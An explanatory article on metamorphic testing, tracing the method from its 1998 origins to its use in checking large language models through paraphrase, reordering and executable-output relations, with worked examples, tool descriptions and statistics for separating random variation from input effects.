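# Metamorphic relations for testing large language models

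## Testing without a known correct answer

Metamorphic testing is a way to check software when the tester does not know the correct output for any single input. The tester runs the system on two or more related inputs and compares the outputs with each other instead of with an answer key. Suppose a system labels hotel reviews as positive or negative. If the tester changes the name of the city in a review, the label should stay the same. If it changes, the system has mislabeled one of the two versions, and the tester can detect this without deciding whether the review was positive. A metamorphic relation, or relation for short, is a property like this one that links several inputs to their outputs and that a correct system should satisfy.

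Three computer scientists proposed the method in 1998 for testing ordinary programs, such as those that search a list or find a route. Researchers now also use it to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text in response to written instructions.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is correct. It may be a human judge or a reference answer in a file. For much everyday software, an oracle is easy to provide, because whoever writes a function to add sales tax knows what it should return for a price of 100. The oracle problem arises when there is no oracle or using one is impractical. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) gives the examples of cryptographic arithmetic on very large numbers and of compilers, where someone would have to establish that the machine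 code does the same thing as the source code.

The usual oracle for a language model is a label written by a person. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) note in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* that new input text is easy to find, but labels for it are scarce and expensive. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that the way people now build software has made the shortage worse. A team that trains its own classifier has to collect labelled examples and can keep some for testing, whereas a team that writes a prompt for a ready-made model never collects any, so it usually has none to test with. Labelled benchmarks exist, but Terragni thinks they rarely match the setting in which a company uses the model. He also thinks that real confidence often requires testing millions of inputs, because failures can be rare and can depend on small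 differences in phrasing.

Paying for more labels would solve only part of this problem. A contract can be summarised well in many ways, so a model's summary may differ greatly from the stored reference and be just as good. Labellers may also disagree about what counts as correct. Some requirements are vague from the start. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a model that should be "helpful" or "unbiased". They add that the same prompt can produce different text on different runs, sometimes even when the model is set to always pick the most probable next word, because hardware and implementations differ. The tester therefore has a specification (a statement of what the system must do) that permits many different outputs, and often has no easy way to tell whether a particular output is one of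 them.

### The 1998 proposal

The method comes from *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), a technical report of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Chen, Cheung and Yiu had the oracle problem in mind, but they began by objecting that passed tests are wasted. Testers normally learn nothing more from a test once a program passes it, although the program may still contain errors. *Metamorphic Testing* proposes using each passed test to create new ones.

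Their first example is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, a search for 25 correctly returns position 6. But the program skips one entry too many whenever it moves into the upper half of the list. The tester can use the correct result to expose this fault. If 25 is at position 6, then searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, should return positions 5 and 7, but the program finds neither number.

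In that case the tester could have checked the first answer by looking at the list. The report's shortest-path example is closer to the situation with language models, because there the first answer is hard to check. Confirming directly that a route through a large network is the shortest would mean comparing it with all the others, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the network. But the shortest distance from *a* to *b* must equal the shortest distance from *b* to *a*, provided, as Chen and colleagues specify, that every link works in both directions. The tester runs the program in both directions, and if the two distances differ, the program is faulty. Without that condition, a correct program could fail the test, because in a city with one-way streets the two distances can differ.

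The example that has become standard is the sine function, for which

$$\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x.$$

The 2004 paper by Chen and colleagues works it through in degrees, where π becomes 180. A program returns 0.8415 for the sine of 57.3°. Without a table or a second program the tester cannot say whether that is right. So the tester runs the program again on 180 − 57.3 = 122.7 and gets 0.8402. The two numbers should be the same, apart from rounding, and they are not. (As it happens the first value is the correct one, but the test makes no use of that.)

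The same paper describes an experiment on another faulty sine program, which gave correct results for the five angles from 0 to π/2 whose sines people know by heart. A tester who checked only those values would have passed the program. The researchers then used each angle as a starting point for ten relations. The program violated at least two of them at every angle, and seven at π/2. One relation failed at all five angles, while sin(x + 2π) = sin x never failed.

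Researchers later applied metamorphic testing to much larger programs. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) recount in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field's first twenty years, how a group led by Le found more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers. The group took a program, ran it on some input, and deleted the statements that this run never reached. The original and shortened versions, once compiled, must behave identically on that input.

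### Definition

A metamorphic relation is an "if ... then" statement about at least two inputs. Write *f* for the function that the system should compute and $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ for the inputs, with *n* at least 2. Cho and colleagues state the usual form as

$$R_i(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n)).$$

The input relation $R_i$ is the condition the inputs must meet, and the output relation $R_o$ is the condition the outputs must then meet. For the sine function, $R_i$ is $x_2 = \pi - x_1$ and $R_o$ is $f(x_2) = f(x_1)$.

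The output relation does not have to be an equality. In a database example from the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues, a query asks for all records that meet condition 1, condition 2 or condition 3. If the tester deletes one of the conditions, the new result must be a subset of the old one. A check that concerns only one input can be useful, but it is not a metamorphic relation. For example, a program that returns 1.3 for a sine must be wrong, because a sine always lies between −1 and 1.

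A more general definition lets the follow-up input depend on the first output as well as the first input. The list search needs this definition because the tester can't pick out the neighbours of position 6 until the program has returned 6. The simple form is nearly always enough for language, and Cho and colleagues list only seven exceptions among the 191 relations they collected from the research literature on language processing.

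### A paraphrase that changed GPT-4's verdict

Cho and colleagues illustrate the method with a fault they found in a late-2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The task was natural language inference, in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two cannot both be true, and "neutral" otherwise.

The tester starts with a source input $x_1$, here a premise and hypothesis, and does not need a label for it. The tester then creates a follow-up input $x_2$ by making the change that the relation describes, in this case a paraphrase. The instructions to the model stay word for word the same, so any difference in the verdict comes from the change in the text or from randomness in the model. The tester runs the model on both inputs, and the two inputs and their outputs form a test group. Two inputs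 with the same meaning should receive the same verdict, so the output relation is $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. GPT-4 returned "neutral" for the source input and "entailment" for the follow-up, which is a violation because the inputs met the input relation but the outputs broke the output relation.

If the paraphrase kept the meaning, both inputs have the same correct verdict, so GPT-4 got at least one of them wrong. If the correct verdict is "neutral", the second answer is wrong. If it is "entailment", the first is wrong, and if it is "contradiction", both are. The tester cannot determine which case applies from the violation alone; someone has to read the texts. Cho and colleagues did, and they note that "neutral" was right because nothing in the premise showed that the man was performing, and he might have been playing at home.

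A person had to do that reading only to find out which answer was wrong, because comparing the two verdicts had already exposed the fault. The method saves labour because somebody has to think of a relation and write the code that applies it only once, and a computer can then run it on as many source inputs as the tester can collect. Terragni describes a single relation as the oracle for any number of tests, without any labels. The tester can report the result as a failure rate, the number of violations divided by the number of test groups.

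### Necessary properties

The argument about GPT-4 assumed that every correct system gives a text and its paraphrase the same verdict, and every use of the method needs a similar assumption. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues makes this part of the definition of a metamorphic relation, which is a necessary property of the function the program should compute and can be deduced logically from that function. Every correct system has this property, so a system that lacks it is certainly faulty. The property need not be sufficient, so incorrect systems may have it too. For example, a sine program that returned 0 for every angle would always satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x.

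A tester can prove that the relation for the sine function is necessary, but for language there is seldom anything to prove a relation from, so the tester has to judge whether every system that meets the specification would satisfy it. A relation that meets this requirement is called valid, and whether it does can depend on details of the specification. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier that labels text positive, neutral or negative. They change "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" and require that the label stay the same. That seems safe with three labels, but if the specification asked for a score from one to ten, a correct system could well score the second sentence higher, and the test would report a fault that doesn't exist. One-way streets cause the same kind of problem in the shortest-path example, though the condition there is easy to state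 and check.

A valid relation can still give misleading results if the follow-up input does not satisfy the input relation. For example, a program that rewords sentences will sometimes change their meaning, and then two different verdicts may both be right. A reported violation that a careful human judge would not call a fault is a false alarm. False alarms are common enough in work on language that testers need to check some violations by hand before treating the raw failure rate as an error rate.

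### The move to language

It took about twenty years for the method to reach language. Cho and colleagues searched for work published from January 1998 to June 2024 and looked through 1,024 papers. They kept 44, all of which test a language-based system with explicitly stated relations, and none of the 44 is older than 2018. (They left out papers that test only for bias, so the true starting date may be a little earlier.)

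The best-known early work is CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language-processing systems, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced. Two of its test types come from metamorphic testing, as its creators acknowledge. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone, for example "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way, or at least not the opposite way: after someone adds "You are lame." to the tweet, the sentiment score should not become more positive. The relations behind such tests are invariance relations and directional relations. Neither kind needs labels, and the researchers could use unlabelled tweets. (CheckList also contains short sentences with known labels, but those are ordinary tests with an oracle.)

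They ran the tests on commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on two research models. Swapping place names changed the prediction in 6.4% to 20.8% of cases, depending on the system. Failure rates varied more with the added insults. One research model never failed, while Google's service rated the tweet noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. These systems are from 2019, and the figures now matter mainly as an early demonstration that the method could find faults in products already on sale.

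*METAL* (2023), by Hyun and colleagues, was the first framework aimed specifically at large language models. Hyun's group tried it on three models and six tasks. Cho and colleagues counted 13 relations in it, and in 2025 they described it as the only earlier work on metamorphic testing of large language models for language-processing tasks.

The survey by Zheng and colleagues, whose search ran to 30 April 2026, gives a very different impression of the size of the field. It covers 93 studies, and the number rose sharply after 2024. Seventy of the 93 test language models or systems built on them, and 34 use a language model to help the tester, for instance by proposing relations or generating follow-up inputs. These two figures add up to 104, so 11 studies must do both.

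The difference is partly real growth and partly scope. Zheng and colleagues count work on program code, conversational agents and systems that retrieve documents before they answer, most of which falls outside the tasks that Cho's group had in mind. They also sometimes define the method loosely. Among the work on factual errors, they discuss SelfCheckGPT, which samples several responses to the same prompt and looks for disagreement between them. Because this comparison involves only one input, it is not a metamorphic relation under the definition in the 2018 review.

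## How a test is run on a language model

The paraphrase test that exposed GPT-4's mistake came from LLMorph, an open-source tool. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes step by step how it works. The tester gives the tool a list of unlabelled texts, a task, one or more relations and the name of the model to test. The tool then builds and runs the test groups and records the violations. Each text usually takes two calls to a language model to get the answers, plus a third if a language model also writes the follow-up input.

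Cho and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o answers a reading question. The one-sentence passage gives "cirque" as the name for the area in which a glacier forms, and the question asks what geological features glaciers form. The instruction tells the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it cannot answer. Under the relation, extra spaces in the input should not change the answer, but GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces. This violates the relation whichever answer is correct. Cho and colleagues say that "unknown" is correct because cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage does not mention it and the instruction rules out outside knowledge.

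### What the test changes

The model's input in this example has two parts, the instruction and the text it applies to. Cho and colleagues write the input as a pair ⟨*i*, *p*⟩, where *i* is the text and *p* is the instruction (the prompt). Their relations change only *i*, so a different answer cannot be due to a change in the instruction. A fixed instruction also matches how many companies use these models, where a developer writes the instruction once and customers supply the text. Because these relations concern only the text, a tester can use them on any system that does the task, including older systems that take no instructions.

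Changing the instruction would test whether the model does the same task when the instruction is worded differently. Suppose "Label this review positive or negative" becomes "Does the writer like the product? Answer positive or negative." If the label changes, the model may have handled the review equally well both times but treated the two instructions as different tasks. Both answers may even be correct, since a customer can like a product and still write an angry review about the delivery. In that case the instructions do specify different tasks, and the answers need not agree.

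Tests that reword the instructions are still useful, because a chatbot's users write their own instructions and its developer needs to know how much the wording matters. Sometimes the instructions are also the only text to change. When a model writes a program from a description, for example, the tester has to reword at least part of that description.

Some texts have several parts. In natural language inference, LLMorph can change the premise, the hypothesis or both, so one source input and one relation can produce three test groups.

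### Writing the follow-up input

LLMorph includes 36 of the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected. For 15 of them, ordinary code changes the text by swapping or deleting characters, shuffling sentences, changing capital letters, imitating typing errors or appending a random sentence from a website. Code is fast and takes little compute, and with a fixed random seed it makes exactly the same change each time. But it doesn't take meaning into account, so replacing characters at random can turn "now" into "not".

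The other 21 relations include changes that are hard to program, such as paraphrasing the input or adding a negation. For these relations, LLMorph gives a language model an instruction and a few worked examples, and the model writes the follow-up input. Cho and colleagues preferred this to older techniques because a language model writes consistently grammatical sentences, which made a separate check for grammar and sense unnecessary.

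This method has its own weaknesses. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, an open model, to write the follow-up inputs, and checked only informally that it made the changes they wanted. They could not fix its random seed, so a second run might produce different inputs. Hermes 2 was also one of the three models they tested, and by default LLMorph has the model under test write its own follow-up inputs. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the results. A model may handle its own wording more easily than wording from another source, which would make the test too easy.

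With either method, the change can be too large. In one of LLMorph's tests of misspelled words, "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?" The relation requires the same answer, but a person who saw only the second question might not understand it.

A change can also be too large even when the text stays fluent. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, had GPT-4 reword descriptions of short programs. One description asked for a function that removes from a list all elements that occur more than once. A reworded version asked it to eliminate "any duplicate integers". Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a function that follows the original description returns 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. Many programmers would read the new version as asking them to keep one 2.

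When a relation requires a different answer, a change to the input that is too small causes a false alarm. Suppose a relation removes the key word from a review and requires the sentiment label to change. If "An excellent film, beautifully acted" becomes "A film, beautifully acted", the review is still positive. A model that labels both versions positive is right, but the test reports a violation.

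An invariance test is weak if the change is too small. Wang and Zhu found descriptions in which GPT-4 had changed little beyond replacing "quantity" with "amount" or "number". The model then wrote very similar programs from all the versions, with the same mistake in each, so comparing the programs did not reveal it.

### Checking that the meaning survived

A tester can remove many bad follow-up inputs before comparing any answers. LLMorph lets the tester attach conditions to a relation and discards test groups that don't meet them. For example, swapping two people in a question about how they are related should not change the answer if the relationship is symmetrical, as marriage is. Parenthood isn't symmetrical, so a test of this relation has to exclude questions about parents and children.

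A paraphrase must keep the original's meaning, which is harder to check automatically. One solution is to use a second model, trained on natural language inference, to estimate whether each version entails the other. Both directions need checking because a version that leaves something out can still be entailed by the original. For example, "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" entails "The plot was weak", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one because it omits the praise for the acting.

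In August 2026 Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, measured how much difference such a filter makes. Their filter gives each source input *x* and follow-up input *x′* the score

$$M(x, x') = \min\big(P(x \text{ entails } x'),\; P(x' \text{ entails } x)\big),$$

so the weaker direction decides. A follow-up input passes if its score is above 0.08. A second filter checks whether the text still reads naturally. It uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. Chen and Besenk had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, compute the perplexity of both versions, and they rejected a follow-up input if the logarithm of the ratio exceeded 0.3. This means that its perplexity could rise by at most about 35%.

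Chen and Besenk wanted to know whether a test finds more faults if it changes the words that most influence a classifier's answer. They tested four small classifiers with 66 million to about 500 million parameters, far smaller than the models behind chatbots. The classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative, sorted news stories into four topics, and sorted reports from software users into bugs, requests and questions. Occlusion, which hides one word at a time and measures how much the prediction changes, worked best for finding the most influential words.

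The study combined four ways of choosing a word, one of them random, with five ways of changing the text, giving 20 configurations. In two of the five, a language model with 20 billion parameters rewrote the sentence. One weakened or removed the influential word, for instance by changing "superb" to "good", and the other added a distracting word from examples the classifier had got wrong. The other three used simple rules to delete the word, put a distracting word at the front, or insert one at random.

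The filters changed which method seemed better at finding faults. When the researchers deleted influential words from film reviews, one classifier changed its answer 17.57% of the time before filtering and 1.71% after. When the language model rewrote the reviews instead, filtering lowered the rate from 7.10% to 2.54%. A tester who looked only at the raw failure rates would have chosen deletion, which was the worse method after filtering.

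Chen and Besenk report that their approach produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as the simple rules. This figure compares the average failure rate after filtering for the two kinds of rewriting, 3.70%, with the average for the three rules. Most of the gain seems to come from the rewriting itself rather than from using occlusion to choose words. When the language model weakened a word, the failure rate was 4.63% if occlusion had chosen the word and 3.91% if it was chosen at random. For inserted words, the rates were 2.76% and 2.67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Rewriting takes longer than applying the rules, at about 4.71 seconds per follow-up input compared with 0.22 seconds.

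To check the filters, Chen and Besenk showed 383 pairs of texts to human judges. Of the follow-up inputs that passed the entailment filter, 94.7% (179 of 189) kept the original label, but so did 66 of the 108 that failed it. (The study's table seems to have the headings for the two kinds of error swapped, since the percentages don't work out as labelled.) A filter that rejects this many good follow-up inputs probably also discards some real faults, so the true rate for the deletion test may lie between 1.71% and 17.57%.

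The input relation has to preserve whatever the specification makes the answer depend on. A filter like this checks meaning only in general, so it can also miss a change that affects the answer. One of the study's own examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The new sentence passes both filters easily, with an entailment score of 0.65 and a perplexity shift of 0.25. Yet if the task is to label sentiment, many readers would no longer call it positive.

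### Comparing the outputs

The catalogue that Cho and colleagues compiled contains several types of output relation.

| Output relation | Example of a change | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | Paraphrase the premise in natural language inference | The two labels match |
| Same meaning | Add typing errors to a question | The two answers mean the same |
| Difference | Replace a comparative word in a question with its antonym | The two answers do not mean the same |
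| Opposite | Swap the people in a question about an asymmetrical relationship | The relationship is reversed, for example from "parent" to "child" |
| Ordering | Add a positive sentence to a review | The second sentiment score is higher |
| Union | Join two texts and ask for all the names in them | The list combines the lists for the separate texts |

Labels are the easiest to compare, because the program only has to check whether two words match. Numbers need a tolerance. In LLMorph's sentiment task, the model gives a score on a continuous scale, and the tool treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1.

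Free text is harder, since two correct answers can share hardly any words. LLMorph uses a small language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

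The closer the result is to 1, the more similar the answers. By default, LLMorph counts two answers as equivalent if the similarity is above 0.8 and as different if it is below 0.4. A similarity of 0.6 therefore violates both relations that require equivalent answers and relations that require different ones.

Cho and colleagues started with a threshold of 0.6, taken from *METAL*, and tried it on a preliminary set of output pairs. They read the pairs and moved the thresholds to the points that kept 75% of the true positives, with the stated aim of reducing false positives. That makes sense if a "positive" is a pair that the program judges equivalent (or, for the other threshold, different), because raising the first threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 makes fewer pairs count as equivalent. The higher threshold also produces more violations. On this reading, about a quarter of the pairs that really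 were equivalent fell below 0.8, and each would cause a false alarm in an invariance test. Anyone who uses the tool for another task should probably reset the thresholds this way on that task's outputs, since the right values depend on how long and how varied the answers are.

Similarity scores can also be wrong. Cho and colleagues found that the program sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a longer reply that meant the same thing. Conversely, two long answers that differ only in a date may get a high score, although at least one of them must be wrong. A tester can avoid many of these errors by asking the model for a label, a number or a short phrase, if the real application can use answers in that form.

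Different types of relation also miss different faulty systems. A classifier that always returns "neutral" passes every test that requires the same label but fails every test that requires a difference. Requiring a difference is a weak test, because any two different wrong answers satisfy it. The opposite relation is stricter, because each first answer allows only one second answer. A system that overlooks every company name will pass the union relation, because the names are missing from its lists for the two separate texts and from its list for the combined text.

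Subset relations work well for searches that return every match. *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example that the results for "Funny Birds" should be a subset of the results for "Birds". A correct system that returns only the ten best matches can break this relation, because the best results for "Funny Birds" may not be among the ten best for "Birds".

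### When the output can be run

When a language model writes programs or database queries, the tester can run two of them and compare their results instead of their text. This requires no similarity threshold, and it works even when two programs look completely different but do the same thing.

Wang and Zhu used metamorphic testing to check programs that GPT-4 had written for HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks. They had GPT-4 write a program from the original description, then reword the description several times and write a program from each version. The function's name, inputs and sample results stayed the same so that all the programs would accept the same data. Another tool generated 20 inputs for the original program. Wang and Zhu ran every program on all 20 and reported the original as faulty if more than half of the other programs gave a different output from it on at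 least one input.

Wang and Zhu needed the majority rule because they wanted to know whether one particular program was wrong. A single disagreement could not show that, because the fault might have been in the other program. LLMorph tests the model itself, so a violation is enough to show that the model made a mistake somewhere. The majority can also be wrong. In the example with the duplicates, the reworded descriptions closely resembled each other, and Wang and Zhu found that in such cases the programs written from them could share a mistake and outvote a correct original.

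In the main experiment, 24 of the 164 programs were wrong. The method found 18 of them (75%) and also flagged 12 of the 140 correct ones (8.6%). Reporting every disagreement instead of using the majority found 83.3% of the faulty programs but flagged 22.1% of the correct ones. *Automatic Validation of LLM-Generated Code with Prompt Paraphrasing* (Wang and Zhu, 2026), a later version of the work, reports similar results for GPT-4o, where the method found 70.6% of the faulty programs and flagged 6.1% of the correct ones.

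*Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Its tool, MRSQLGen, also uses relations other than equality. In the paper's example, a user asks for the names of all customers who placed orders in 2024. The database stores full dates such as 2024-01-15, but the model writes a query that looks for orders dated exactly "2024". The query runs without an error and returns an empty list, so the user may conclude that nobody ordered anything in 2024.

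MRSQLGen rewrites the question in several ways and runs the resulting queries on the same database. The original query returned an empty list, *R*. One version of the question covers May 2024, and its result should be a subset of *R*. It returns Bob and Charlie, which violates the relation. Another version covers 2023 to 2024, and its result should contain everything in *R*. It returns four names, and the relation holds because every list contains the empty list. A third version keeps the question but tells the model to think step by step. Its result should equal *R*, but it contains four names, which is a second violation. Two of the three relations fail, and the tool flags the original query.

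In general, the tool flags a query if more than a proportion ρ of its *n* relations fail:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[R_i \text{ fails}] > \rho n.$$

For a majority vote, ρ is one half. The example shows why one relation is not enough. A query that wrongly returns nothing always passes the test with the longer period, but the test with the shorter period catches it as long as there was an order in May.

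The database would not have caught this mistake. Lin and colleagues studied 3,968 incorrect queries from two models and found that 77.62% were valid SQL that did not match the user's intention. Only about 19% had syntax errors or other problems that normally produce an error message.

MRSQLGen's performance is measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of faulty queries the tool finds with the share of its warnings that are right. For queries written by CodeLlama, an open model for programming, MRSQLGen scored 0.805 on one benchmark and 0.944 on a second, more than twice the score of SelfCheckGPT on both. But a high F1 score is easier to reach when most queries are wrong. If nine out of ten were wrong, a tool that flagged every query would score about 0.95. Comparing methods on the same queries is therefore more informative than the score itself.

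*Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (2025) first tests how the model matches the question to the tables and columns of the database, and then tests the query. Some of its relations change the comparison range or an expression such as "highest", and others change the whole database. Its F1 scores range from 69.36% to 82.76%. Testing the first step separately should help locate a fault, since a model that picks the wrong table will write a wrong query even if its SQL is otherwise correct.

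Running the output makes the comparison exact, but only for the data the tester uses. Two programs that agree on 20 inputs may differ on the next one, and two queries that aren't equivalent may return the same rows from a small database. Such false matches seem to be uncommon for SQL. Lin and colleagues inspected 100 queries that differed from the reference query but returned the same result, and 98 were correct.

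An exact comparison can also be too strict. If the user did not ask for a particular order, two correct queries may return the same rows in different orders, so the program should compare the results as sets. Some relations that look obvious have exceptions. The customers who ordered in May 2024 are always a subset of those who ordered in 2024, but the five largest orders in May need not be among the five largest of the year.

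### Repeated runs

All these comparisons must allow for the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose a model that labels reviews as positive or negative has a 90% chance of labelling a certain review correctly each time it runs, and that paraphrasing the review doesn't change this chance. If the tester runs each version once, the two labels will still disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

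A disagreement of this kind still reveals a fault, but it is not evidence that the paraphrase caused it, since the tester might have found the same fault by running the original review twice. A developer needs to know the cause to choose a fix. Training on more varied text may help if the model is sensitive to wording, while the developer could take a majority vote over several runs if the model is unstable.

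To separate random variation from the effect of changing the input, the tester can also run the model twice on the same input and use the result as a baseline. Cho and colleagues' catalogue includes a relation for this. In LLMorph's experiments, the models violated it in about 10% of test groups, the same rate as when the tool changed capital letters.

In a similar comparison, Wang and Zhu gave GPT-4 the same description five times instead of rewording it and still found 14 of the 24 faulty programs (58.3%). Rewording raised this to 18. Simple repetition could therefore find most of the faults that their method found, though with so few programs, exactly how much the rewording contributed is uncertain.

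The baseline has its own random error. Suppose a tester runs a model twice on each of 200 unchanged texts, and the answers disagree for 16 of them, or 8%. For another 200 texts the tester compares the original with a paraphrase, and the answers disagree for 28, or 14%. The failure rate seems to have nearly doubled. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can pool the two groups, which gives 44 disagreements in 400 pairs, or 11%, and divide the difference by its standard error:

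$$z = \frac{0.14 - 0.08}{\sqrt{0.11 \times 0.89 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 1.9.$$

The usual 5% threshold for a two-sided test is 1.96, so the result falls just short. The paraphrases may well have an effect, but these data don't establish it. With the same percentages and 400 pairs in each group, *z* would be about 2.7, well past the threshold.

This calculation treats the two groups as independent samples. If the tester uses the same 200 texts for both comparisons, which is usually more convenient, a different test is appropriate, because some texts are difficult and will produce disagreements with or without a paraphrase. McNemar's test ignores the texts that disagree in both comparisons and looks only at those that disagree in one. If 10 texts disagree in both, then 18 disagree only after the paraphrase and 6 only without it, and

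$$z = \frac{18 - 6}{\sqrt{18 + 6}} \approx 2.4.$$

The totals are still 28 and 16, but the difference is now statistically significant. The tester therefore has to keep the result for each text, because the totals don't show how many texts disagreed in both comparisons.

Another option is to run every input several times and compare the most common answers. In the example with 90% accuracy, if the runs are independent, taking the majority answer from five runs reduces the chance of an accidental disagreement from 18% to about 1.7%. This requires five times as many model calls. It also hides faults that occur only some of the time, which a user who asks once will still encounter at their full rate. Testers should therefore count single runs to measure how often the product fails, and use repeated runs or the baseline to find out whether a particular change makes it fail more often.

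## Reordering, rewording and reformatting the input

A conclusion follows from its premises in whatever order they appear. This makes reordering the premises of a deduction one of the few changes to a text for which a tester can prove a relation instead of having to judge it. If a source input consists of premises $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ and a question $q$, and π rearranges the numbers 1 to *n*, a correct system satisfies

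$$f(p_1, \ldots, p_n, q) = f(p_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, p_{\pi(n)}, q).$$

The proof holds only if each premise means the same thing in every position. "Anna is older than Beth. She is older than Carla" breaks this condition because "she" has nobody to refer to when the sentences are reversed. A tester can exclude such cases by requiring every premise to use names instead of pronouns.

### The premises of a deduction

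In early 2024 models were far from satisfying this relation. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave four models logic problems built from invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz". The conclusion always followed from the premises, and an answer counted as correct only if the model proved it and every step of the proof was valid. (Without that rule, a model that answered "yes" to everything would have had a perfect score in every order.) Each proof needed between 4 and 12 rules. The researchers presented the rules in the order in which the proof uses them, in the reverse order, or shuffled to various degrees. With 12 rules, the models produced this share of correct proofs:

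| Model | Order of the proof | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order given. When the next rule did not apply yet, they often hallucinated a fact that made it apply.

Rearranging the input can make a task easier as well as harder. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) reports that, in tests with witness statements, shuffling raised GPT-4o's score by about 8 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 16. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that most of the models tested committed fewer fallacies when the premises were in reverse order, as people do.

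Later results suggest a smaller effect. *RiddleBench* (2025) tested QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out its working before it answers. Shuffling the clues lowered the model's accuracy from 42.47% to 35.77% on puzzles about family relationships and from 17.66% to 13.97% on seating puzzles.

The effect was smaller still in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, October 2026). Jiang and Zhai gave models statements such as "James is in front of Andrew", which together describe a queue of 4 to 1,024 people, and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of OpenAI's models by at most 1.4 percentage points, even though these models did little or no reasoning before answering.

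This doesn't show that the 2024 effect has disappeared. Jiang and Zhai's statements were in random order to begin with, so they compared one random order with another. In the 2024 results, most of the drop in accuracy came from departing from the order of the proof, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy varied only between 76.0% and 84.5% across all the other orders. The queue question also has a shortcut, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. It always concerns the two people at the ends, so one statement about either of them is enough to answer it.

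The same study found better evidence of progress in GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model whose reasoning effort the user can set. For this test, Jiang and Zhai also reworded some statements in the follow-up input, changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 79.2% of pairs with reasoning switched off and in 99.4% at high effort. Reasoning seems to have removed most of the sensitivity to order, at least on a simple task and for queues of up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, agreement at high effort was only 67.0%. They had also changed how they chose which statements to reword, so the longer queue may not be the only cause.

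That last test also shows that agreement can be misleading. The highest agreement, 82.5%, came from the low-effort setting, which was right 64.5% of the time on the original version and 53.0% on the reworded one, where guessing would score 50% on either. The study's correction for chance implies that about nine in ten of the model's answers were the same word, so most pairs would have agreed by chance.

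### Sentences in a passage and retrieved documents

Outside logic problems, order often carries meaning. "Maria took the medicine. She fell ill" suggests that the medicine made Maria ill, and the reverse order suggests that she took it as a cure. Words such as "the former" depend on order more directly. If the tester swaps the two towns in "The firm has an office in Leeds. It has another in York. The former closed in May", the passage still reads well, but "the former" now refers to the York office.

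The catalogue of relations that Cho and colleagues compiled includes two that seem to contradict each other but can both be valid, for different texts. In one, reversing the order of the sentences in a passage should leave the answer to a question about it unchanged, while in the other, changing the order of actions should change the answer. In a third relation, swapping the phrases around a joining word should leave the sentiment unchanged. That is doubtful for "The room was small, but the staff were lovely", because many readers take the part after "but" as the main point and would find the swapped sentence less favourable.

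A tester can narrow the input relation by replacing pronouns with names, adding explicit dates or times, and leaving out texts that tell a story. Chen, Chi and colleagues had to do something similar when they extended their experiment to school arithmetic problems. They took problems with at least five sentences and discarded those whose sentences could not be reordered without changing the answer, for example because they followed a series of events. In the rest, they kept the last sentence in place, rearranged the others by hand and checked that the answer was still the same.

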